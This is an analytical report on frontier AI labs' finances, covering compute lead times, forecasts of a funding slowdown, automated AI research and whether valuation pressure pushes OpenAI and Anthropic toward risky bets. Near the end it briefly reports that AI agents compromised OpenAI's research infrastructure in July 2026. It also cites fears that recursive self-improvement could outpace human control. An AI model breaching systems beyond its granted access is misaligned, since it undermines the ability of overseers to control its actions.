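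If S&P lowers Oracle's credit rating one more step, it will no longer class the company's bonds as investment grade, and many funds cannot hold bonds below that level. Oracle still planned to raise $20 billion from new shares and bonds in November, so investors have not stopped funding it.

OpenAI does not face an immediate cash shortage. The $10 billion it cut from its target is less than three months of its expected cash burn for 2026, and small compared with its reported reserves. But it relies on partners such as Oracle, with which it has a $300 billion contract, to build much of its future computing capacity. If lenders stopped funding Oracle's data centres, OpenAI could run short of new compute while it still had plenty of cash.

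## How much would a funding squeeze slow frontier AI?

If lenders stopped funding new data centres tomorrow, the frontier labs would still have much more compute in a year than they have today. Turning money into better models involves several steps, most of which take months or years.

After a lab or its cloud supplier orders chips and arranges buildings and power, the lab uses the chips to run experiments, train new models and serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A compute shortage would therefore slow the search for better methods as well as limit the size of the next model.

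| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Renting existing chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant for it | 2–3 years |
| Expanding a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Getting chips running after their sale | Six weeks to six months |
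| Training a frontier model | About two months |

Epoch AI estimated the first six delays in a 2025 essay on lead times. The installation time comes from its documentation on chip users, and the length of a training run from its *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned.

Some steps can overlap, and a determined builder can work faster than average, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But money a lab raises today for a new data centre will usually not affect its models for about two years.

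### Why compute would keep growing

Signed contracts would keep new chips arriving even after investors lost interest. The lenders financing Anthropic's Google-designed chips pay out their $34.5 billion only as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects about $24 billion to be paid out by summer 2027. The building lease at the Lake Mariner site lasts ten years. OpenAI also rents mostly on long contracts, so its current chips will stay available for years.

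So if investors pulled back in early 2027, these labs might not see much effect on their compute until 2028. The main exception is capacity that a supplier has promised but still has to borrow money to build, as with some of Oracle's data centres.

The world's stock of compute would keep growing after the contracted deliveries ended, unless spending fell very far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. (The H100 is an older AI chip that analysts use as a unit of compute.) Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, and after that each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, as it has historically. The table shows how many times larger the stock would become each year if nobody retired any chips.

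| Year | Spending stays at its 2026 level | Spending halves in 2027 and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 2027 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2028 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 2029 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 2030 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

If spending stayed flat, the world would have six times as much compute at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. If spending halved, it would have three and a half times as much, and if compute tripled every year, it would have 81 times as much. A funding squeeze would probably slow compute growth severely, from threefold a year to about 1.5-fold.

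### How many years would a slowdown cost?

Suppose a lab needs 27 times its present compute to build some future model. If its compute triples every year, it reaches that level in three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). If its compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, it needs about eight years, so the slower growth delays the model by about five years.

Better algorithms can shorten this delay because they let a lab get the same performance from less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that a year of algorithmic progress is worth about as much as a 3.5-fold increase in compute. For simplicity, suppose the factor is three. Over three normal years, the lab's "effective" compute then grows 729-fold (27 from hardware times 27 from algorithms).

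If finding better algorithms also requires compute, a funding squeeze slows algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. The next table shows how long the lab would take to make those three years' worth of progress if compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year.

| How far algorithmic progress depends on compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.5-fold | 4.4 years | 1.4 years |
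| Half | 3.2-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Entirely | 2.25-fold | 8.1 years | 5.1 years |

The same cut in funding could therefore delay a lab by a year and a half to five years, depending on how much its researchers can learn without running more experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues assume full dependence. They measure progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measure. In their model, the algorithms' efficiency A improves according to:

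dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate. When training compute grows at that rate too, the time horizon follows:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The remaining term, γ, measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the time horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year when compute grows fourfold. If the growth rate halved, compute would take two years to quadruple instead of one, so it would double each year and the time horizon would grow only 1.8-fold.

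As a check, the paper compared smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, and the test concerns only γ. It does not test whether new algorithms need compute, which matters most for the length of the delay.

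When the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, September 2025 | Investment keeps growing | Training compute grows 4–5-fold a year, reaching about 1,000 times its 2025 level by 2030 |
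| Epoch AI's essay on lead times, 2025 | Investors wait for results before paying for the next expansion | A lab's first $1 trillion of computing equipment slips from about 2030 to 2035 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenAI spends what it projected, and progress needs compute | AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| A limit on the cost of one training system | AI has no very large commercial success by about 2028 | Compute growth falls from about 3.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year |

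These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about funding. *AI in 2030* describes what happens if investment continues and calls investment the largest uncertainty. The other three describe ways investment could fall short.

The lead-time essay argues that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and decide on the next. Each tenfold step also takes about a year longer than the one before, since a company that once rented chips must now build power plants and eventually chip factories. The essay allows that the added time could be much shorter, perhaps four months per step.

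The argument that spending will reach a limit is simpler. Suppose the largest training system costs $25 billion in 2026 and the cost keeps rising 2.35-fold a year. It would reach about $140 billion in 2028, which a very rich company might be able to afford, and about $760 billion in 2030. That is more than the combined capital spending Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast for 2026. Once spending on the largest system stops growing, its compute grows only as fast as chips improve, perhaps 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase in compute would take more than twenty years, compared with about six years at 3.5-fold a year.

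Compute growth has not slowed much so far. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

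These figures fit *AI in 2030* best, and they count against the lead-time essay's starting point that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. The largest single sites do show one sign of longer lead times. Their record computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but its researchers expected no site meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027 (reposted in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Labs can get around this limit by training one model across several sites.

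But most of the compute that arrived in 2026 came from decisions made in 2025 or earlier, so this year's growth is a poor test of what will happen after 2028. The argument about cost also depends on AI not succeeding commercially. The two leading labs' annualized revenue of more than $100 billion makes a $140 billion system in 2028 look more affordable than it did in 2025, though it does much less to make a $760 billion system affordable in 2030.

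Recent progress fits Whitfill and colleagues' model less well. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The exponential growth rate roughly doubled, yet OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The analysis predicts that the faster pace will fade once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, takes up a sizable share of labs' compute. If so, the model could be wrong about the past two years and still describe later years fairly well.

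OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown even if it raises all the money it wants. It expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and has reportedly forecast $856 billion for 2026–2030. To reach that total at a steady growth rate, its spending would have to grow about 65 percent a year, compared with 200 percent in 2026. If each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of fourfold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the company would then progress at a little over half its former pace.

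### Getting more research from the same chips

A lab short of money can still keep its research growing faster than the world's compute, for example by taking a larger share of existing chips. The shares below assume that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the world's running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
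| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | — | 38% |

If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs used about half of them. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many other uses.

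This leaves some room to grow, but not for long. If the world's compute grew 1.5-fold a year and the five labs' compute kept tripling, the labs' share would double every year and pass 100 percent in less than a year and a half. OpenAI and Anthropic alone, with about 18 percent, would reach that point in two and a half years. In practice, both groups would hit a limit sooner, because the chips' owners need many of them for their own businesses. A lab would also have to outbid other users while short of money.

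One lab can gain compute without increasing the total available to frontier labs. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Much of that capacity had belonged to a rival's AI programme.

A single training run has more room to grow than a lab's total compute. *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest runs use only about 2.5 percent of the world's compute while running. Even if the world's compute stayed flat, a lab could triple the size of its largest run each year for two years, but it would have to take the chips from its experiments, its customers or other companies. The lead-time essay expected labs to keep expanding runs this way for only another one or two years after 2025.

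Moving capacity from users to research would be quicker, since the lab already controls the machines. If a lab splits its compute equally between users and research, moving half of the users' share would raise research compute by 50 percent. Moving all of it would double research compute but leave the lab with almost nothing to sell. Anthropic had less to gain from this in 2025, when most of its compute already went to research and training.

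Customers already want more than the labs can serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages. Better software and chips suited to the work help a little. According to *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. After a year of such gains, a lab whose usage stayed flat could serve its customers with about 44 percent fewer chips and give the freed chips to its researchers. But usage is growing too fast for that, and a lab that needs cash has a strong reason to move chips from research to paying customers, which would make the slowdown worse.

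A lab that doubled its share of the world's compute and moved half of the compute that serves its users to research would triple its research compute, an increase equal to one year of growth at the old pace. It could not repeat this the next year, because both changes draw on a limited supply.

Computing hardware bought cheaply from failed companies would probably add less. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves 29 percent for everyone else. If a third of that 29 percent came up for sale in a slump and the five frontier labs bought all of it, their compute would rise by about a quarter. The gain would be smaller in practice because the labs already rent some of those machines.

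Lower chip rents could matter more, since a lab with a fixed budget could rent twice as many chips if prices halved. But rents have risen this year. They would halve only if other customers wanted much less compute, and many of those customers also buy the labs' models.

### Could automated research make up the difference?

Gains from automating research could keep growing, unlike extra chips from users or failed companies. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

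The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 times when the data include other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Evidence from Anthropic's programmers supports the same conclusion. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree.

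Automation can replace lost funding only to the extent that research labour can replace compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by only 46 percent, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If a squeeze halved a lab's R&D compute, progress would slow by 27 percent, and the lab would need 76 percent more research labour to make up for it. An increase of that size is achievable if coding agents really have doubled researchers' output.

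Tadepalli also argues that METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. As AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and counting that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use compute too. If Tadepalli is right, a highly automated lab would still slow down noticeably if its money ran short.

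AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and the agents would soon compete for compute with the experiments they design.

Some observers think automating AI research will soon matter far more than funding. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met this threshold, and calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential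 RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion by extrapolation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though this doesn't show that it will happen.

Contracts already cover much of the compute that AI labs will receive in 2027, so a funding squeeze that began now would have most of its effect from 2028 onward. If automated research keeps accelerating until then, the squeeze may come too late to delay the models that matter most. If the acceleration stalls and new algorithms still need large experiments, progress that would once have taken three years could take six or more.

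## Does the need to justify valuations push labs toward riskier bets?

A funding squeeze might take until 2028 to slow the growth of a lab's compute, but a lab can change how it uses what it has almost immediately. In March 2026, OpenAI moved compute from Sora, its video generator, to Codex, its coding agent, according to ThePrint. Whether the move made its strategy riskier depends on the kind of risk.

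A lab can lose its investors' money, bet on technology that may not work, or endanger people outside the company. A single decision can raise one of these risks and lower another.

| Decision | Losing investors' money | Betting on unproven technology | Endangering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a ten-year contract for compute to run existing models | Higher | Little change | Little change |
| Sell advertising in a chatbot | Lower if the advertising sells | Lower | Higher if answers start to favour advertisers |
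| Build AI that automates AI research | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Release a finished model with less testing | Lower at first | Little change | Higher |
| Research how to control advanced AI | Higher | Higher | Lower if the research succeeds |

The usual economic argument that a struggling company will gamble is about financial risk. Even if AI labs do gamble this way, it doesn't follow that they are endangering anyone.

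### Why owners may choose the worse plan

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account of risk-shifting by a company in debt. Owners keep whatever is left after the company pays its creditors, but if it fails they lose only what they invested.

Suppose a lab owes 100. It can follow a safe plan that brings in 90, or take a gamble that has a 30 percent chance of bringing in 200 and otherwise brings in nothing.

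| Plan | Expected total | Creditors expect | Owners expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan that brings in 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Gamble | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Safe plan that brings in 140 | 140 | 100 | 40 |

The gamble is worth less than the safe plan, but the owners prefer it because the safe plan leaves them nothing. Choosing the gamble cuts the creditors' expected repayment from 90 to 30. If the safe plan brought in 140 instead, the owners would keep 40 and have no reason to gamble.

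They prefer the gamble once the safe plan brings in less than 130. A lab whose ordinary business weakened from 140 to 120 would therefore switch, even though that business was still worth twice as much as the gamble. Disappointing revenue could make a lab reckless well before it ran out of money.

Lenders can anticipate this temptation and may charge more interest, demand collateral or limit what the borrower can do, so owners often bear the cost in advance. The public can't protect itself this way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses companies that are "judgment-proof", meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. A lab with $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether an accident costs other people $20 billion or $2 trillion.

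Trout works for a company that insures AI, and he recommends making some insurance compulsory, but this part of his argument follows from simple arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to a lab with no debt. A lab with good finances would have more to lose in court, but probably not enough to make it take full account of a catastrophe.

### Do compute commitments work like debt?

Frontier labs have fairly little ordinary debt but have promised to buy enormous amounts of compute. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) calls the unrecorded obligations from chip financing "shadow balance sheets". When a lab must pay whether or not it uses the machines, the money is divided as it would be with a loan, with the supplier getting a fixed sum and the lab's owners keeping anything left over.

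The commitments are less like debt while compute is scarce. A lab that doesn't need its machines can try to rent them to somebody else, and a supplier whose customer fails can look for another. Both options would disappear in a slump, so the commitments would be most like debt when the labs could least afford them.

Commitments also create different incentives from loans. If a lab has to pay for a chip anyway, using it for research costs only the revenue the lab could have earned by serving customers. That cost is high when demand is strong. If demand fell, the chip might otherwise sit idle, so even a long-shot experiment would cost almost nothing. A lab could then use more of its compute for speculative research even if it had no wish to gamble with other people's money.

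OpenAI's position depends almost entirely on whether its revenue grows. It has committed about $750 billion to compute through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, it would take in $200 billion from 2027 to 2030, far less than it has committed. If its revenue instead grew at a constant rate from its forecast of $105 billion in 2027 to its forecast of $350 billion in 2030, it would take in about $850 billion over those four years.

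With flat revenue, OpenAI looks like the lab whose safe plan brings in 90. On its own forecasts, it is closer to the 140 case, though it must also pay its staff and other costs. There is no public figure for how much of the $750 billion it would owe if it used none of the capacity.

### Shareholders and founders

A high valuation is not a debt, so if OpenAI turned out to be worth $400 billion instead of the $852 billion at which investors valued it in March, it would not owe them the difference. A lower valuation would still hurt, because the company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same money, and the shares it gives employees would be worth less. But owners of a valuable company also have a lot to lose, which is a reason for caution.

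Some investors have rights that make them more like lenders. SoftBank bought $30 billion of preferred shares in OpenAI in February 2026, according to Peterson. Holders of preferred shares often get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything, although OpenAI's exact terms are unknown. If investors had put 100 into such shares and a buyer offered 90 for the whole lab, founders and employees with ordinary shares would get nothing from the sale, so they might prefer a risky bet. Preferred shares usually become ordinary shares when a company lists on a stock exchange, so Anthropic's offering probably reduced the temptation to take such risks.

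OpenAI has also reportedly promised some investors a minimum return. In May 2026 it announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that it controls. Peterson cites reports that outside investors in the company will get a return of at least 17.5 percent, up to a cap, and that OpenAI guaranteed they could exit after five years. This is close to borrowing, since OpenAI keeps the gains above the cap and may have to pay if the business disappoints. The money pays for helping businesses use AI, though, which is not a very risky bet and is less risky than the financing.

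Founders' control could make a lab take more risk or less, because a founder with enough votes can take a gamble that other shareholders oppose or refuse one that they want. Most founders have much of their wealth in one company, so failure would hurt them more than it would hurt a venture fund with shares in fifty startups. But a founder who cares more about building AGI than about money may accept a gamble that an owner interested only in returns would turn down.

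### Agents, automated research and AGI

In 2025, OpenAI's forecasts relied heavily on products that barely existed. It expected ChatGPT to earn $50 billion in 2029, about 40 percent of its revenue that year, according to Calcalist. It expected agents and other products it had not yet launched to be its main sources of revenue by the end of the decade. SoftBank planned to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder, but SoftBank was also one of OpenAI's main backers, so its plan was weak evidence of demand from other customers.

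That bet on unproven technology has partly succeeded. Coding agents are now among the labs' best-selling products, and Claude Code helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI. Spending on agents in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a lab is desperate, because the lab may be responding to customer demand.

Automated AI research is a better example of a risky bet. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals, ahead of speeding up the economy and giving everyone a personal AGI. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believe AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

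OpenAI has already made some progress toward this. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users have since reached $23,000 a day.

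The technology works, but unevenly. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. OpenAI can also recover some of the cost if its researchers build better products sooner, so the spending isn't an all-or-nothing gamble like the one in the example.

The danger to other people is harder to limit. If AI gets good enough at improving its successors, each improvement could speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear AI would then improve faster than people learn to control it. OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI."

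It is much less clear that OpenAI is taking this risk to satisfy investors. Peterson found that the company had talked publicly about AI researchers and RSI before its March funding round, but he could not tell whether investors were counting on them when they agreed on the price. The leaked forecasts described here include figures for ChatGPT, advertising and total revenue, but none for AGI.

OpenAI's plans for compute fit the risk-shifting hypothesis better. In February 2026, it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn through 2030 fell from $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that spending can rise while cash burn falls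 because OpenAI's partners are paying for much of the construction.

The theory predicts a larger bet in which partners put up more of the money. But Stan notes that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February figure left out. OpenAI had also raised its forecast for 2030 sales from $284 billion, which The Information reported earlier in the year, to $350 billion in July. It may have ordered more compute simply because it expected more customers.

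Those forecasts are a weak basis for a large bet. Revenue would have to grow about 77 percent a year to get from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The investor Jim Chanos has suggested that OpenAI's projections may be "just guesses". Cash burn for 2026 is also running well above earlier forecasts, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), so the improvement OpenAI projected in July already looks doubtful.

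### Advertising, services and closed projects

Much of OpenAI's response to pressure was more cautious. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. He told the company to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, describes this as choosing mass popularity over moonshots such as AGI. A lab that wanted to gamble would more likely have put the moonshots first.

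OpenAI went further in 2026. Altman, finance chief Sarah Friar and senior executive Fidji Simo reviewed the company's projects and decided to put resources into selling Codex to businesses, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. They also backed advertising in ChatGPT. By August, OpenAI had wound down the Sora app, ended a partnership with Disney and shelved its web browser, Atlas.

Advertising is the largest new source of revenue. OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026).

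| Year | Forecast advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion |

Selling advertisements carries little technical risk for OpenAI because it needs no scientific breakthrough, and the company's trial reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under two months. But the advertising forecast is very ambitious, since it assumes that 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products every week by 2030, each worth about $36 a year in advertising. Investors who pay for fortyfold growth could lose a lot of money if it doesn't happen.

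Advertising could also harm users. Axios points out that it might undermine the idea that a chatbot works for its user, and that critics blame ads for encouraging companies to keep people online as long as possible. This danger is different from losing control of advanced AI and probably smaller, but it comes directly from the search for quicker revenue.

Security products and business services should also bring in money sooner than AGI. Forlini reports that OpenAI describes its Daybreak security programme as a major focus and says its advertising is growing quickly. But the potential income from services is limited. Peterson compares them with Accenture, whose free cash flow of $10.9 billion in its 2025 financial year is about 3 percent of what OpenAI would need each year to justify its March valuation in his main case.

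Services alone therefore couldn't justify OpenAI's valuation. If the company were choosing its strategy to justify that figure, services would be an odd use of management time, unless they also led customers to buy more AI. More likely, OpenAI needs revenue now and will take it where it can.

The closures have an ambiguous effect on risk because they save money but leave the company relying on fewer projects. If a lab has four unrelated projects, each with a 30 percent chance of success, there is a 24 percent chance that all four will fail. If it keeps only one, and the extra resources don't improve that project's chances, the risk of having no success rises to 70 percent.

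OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the narrower strategy in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that high demand had left compute limited, which made it hard to maintain two separate kinds of model. On this account, OpenAI closed Sora because the company's other work was more valuable, and it would have faced the same choice even with better finances.

In November, OpenAI also disbanded its robotics team. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the company said it wanted to speed up its work on robots, because it had found that its general models could control them directly. The researchers moved to other teams, and OpenAI still plans to build a humanoid robot. Shao notes that the company was also under pressure to cut costs and focus on a few products. Both reasons could be true, but neither suggests that OpenAI was making a risky bet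 to rescue its finances.

### Do weaker labs gamble more?

If weak finances make labs take more risks, OpenAI should now be taking more than Anthropic or Google, and Anthropic should have taken more in 2025 than after its revenue surged.

| Lab | Finances | Large bets | Quicker revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter | Automated research and a larger compute plan | Codex, advertising, services and security |
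| Anthropic, 2025 | Operating loss of over $8 billion for the year | A $50 billion infrastructure plan | Coding tools for businesses |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Close to break-even | Automated research, drug discovery and about $895 billion of commitments | Coding tools and services, but no advertising |
| Google, 2026 | Large profits from other businesses | Up to $205 billion of capital spending, and video models | Already has advertising and cloud computing |

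Anthropic is the most useful comparison because its finances changed quickly. In 2025, it lost about $1.74 for every dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.60. It made one big bet that year, an infrastructure plan worth more than five times its annualized revenue. But its main business was coding tools, which customers were already buying.

After its revenue surged, Anthropic took on far larger compute commitments, bought the biotech startup Coefficient Bio and kept automating its own research. It also turned down an easy source of revenue by announcing in a Super Bowl commercial that its Claude chatbot would stay ad-free. Risk-shifting would predict fewer large bets once the owners had more to lose, but Anthropic made more, probably because it could afford them.

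Google's behavior is a little more evidence against the hypothesis. When OpenAI dropped Sora to save computing power, Google and xAI carried on with video, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Google had more money and kept the speculative project. By October, OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back. One product is limited evidence, and Google doesn't publish enough about its AI division to show how it chooses between safe and risky projects.

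Less successful labs have mostly retreated. S&P Global reviewed 14 leading generative AI startups from early 2024, most of them model developers, and found that nine had stalled by early 2026. Of the ten best funded, three had gone bankrupt, lost most of their value to other companies that hired their staff, or otherwise greatly declined. Most of the others had raised no more money or had changed strategy once they could not keep up with the leaders. Investors were also moving money from pure research toward practical products. These startups might have wanted to make riskier bets, but nobody was offering them enough money to do so.

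OpenAI stands out for how much it has committed to spend relative to its revenue. Spread evenly over five years, its $750 billion of commitments would cost $150 billion a year, three times its current annualized revenue. Anthropic's commitments, spread over about twenty years, would cost roughly half its current revenue each year. This is what the hypothesis predicts if risk means losing investors' money.

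The timing weakens that evidence. S&P Global estimated in February 2026 that OpenAI had already committed to more than $1 trillion of infrastructure over ten years. OpenAI therefore made most of its largest bets before Anthropic overtook it and well before its own revenue stalled. Those commitments may have caused its financial pressure more than they resulted from it. The main exception is the larger compute plan in July, since by August Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.

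One episode is evidence against a simple link between financial pressure and the danger labs pose to others. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, even though it had confidentially filed to go public the month before. OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it might seem. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers used about 85 percent of the freed computing capacity on other models.

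The weaker lab has therefore staked more money relative to its size, but it doesn't clearly rely more on unproven technology. As the pressure has grown, OpenAI has shifted toward products that bring in revenue sooner.

### How much does belief in AGI explain?

A lab's managers may choose a risky plan because they think it is more likely to succeed than outsiders do. In the example, the gamble has a 30 percent chance of bringing in 200, so it is worth 60, less than the safe plan's 90. If the managers put the chance at anything above 45 percent, they would value the gamble more than the safe plan and choose it even if the lab had no debt. At 50 percent, for instance, they would value it at 100. They would make the same choice as owners who were shifting risk onto creditors, but because they believed it was the better plan.

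Altman and Pachocki, two of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, a lab that falls behind on automated research may be unable to catch up, so it makes sense to buy more compute than today's customers need. But they have a financial interest in making this prediction, because it helps justify OpenAI's valuation.

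OpenAI's earlier choices suggest that the belief is real. The company closed a robotics team in 2020, long before it faced today's revenue gap, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. OpenAI gives much the same reason for dropping side projects now. Some investors also held similar views early on. Peterson notes that Dan Roberts of Sequoia was writing in 2023 about compounding investments in intelligence.

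Belief also explains why labs with such different finances pursue automated research. Anthropic is pursuing it even though its finances are much stronger than OpenAI's. Risk-shifting or a shortage of money would not easily explain that.

OpenAI's financial needs explain its move into advertising much better than a belief that AGI is close. A company convinced that AGI was close and that money was no obstacle would have little reason to build an advertising business. Financial needs also explain part of the closures, along with competition for scarce compute.

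Believing in AGI also doesn't always make people less cautious. Pachocki wrote in September that he expected and hoped for a "voluntary slowdown" as AI sped up AI research, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. He and Altman had already argued that competition between companies and countries was hard to escape. A lab can build a technology it thinks is dangerous because it expects its rivals to build it.

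Valuations matter most because they help labs raise the money to act on these beliefs. Whatever its founders thought about AGI, OpenAI could not burn $45 billion in a year without investors willing to pay for distant profits. So far, high valuations have enabled labs to make large bets more than they have forced labs to make them. When OpenAI found it harder to raise money, it looked for customers and advertisers.

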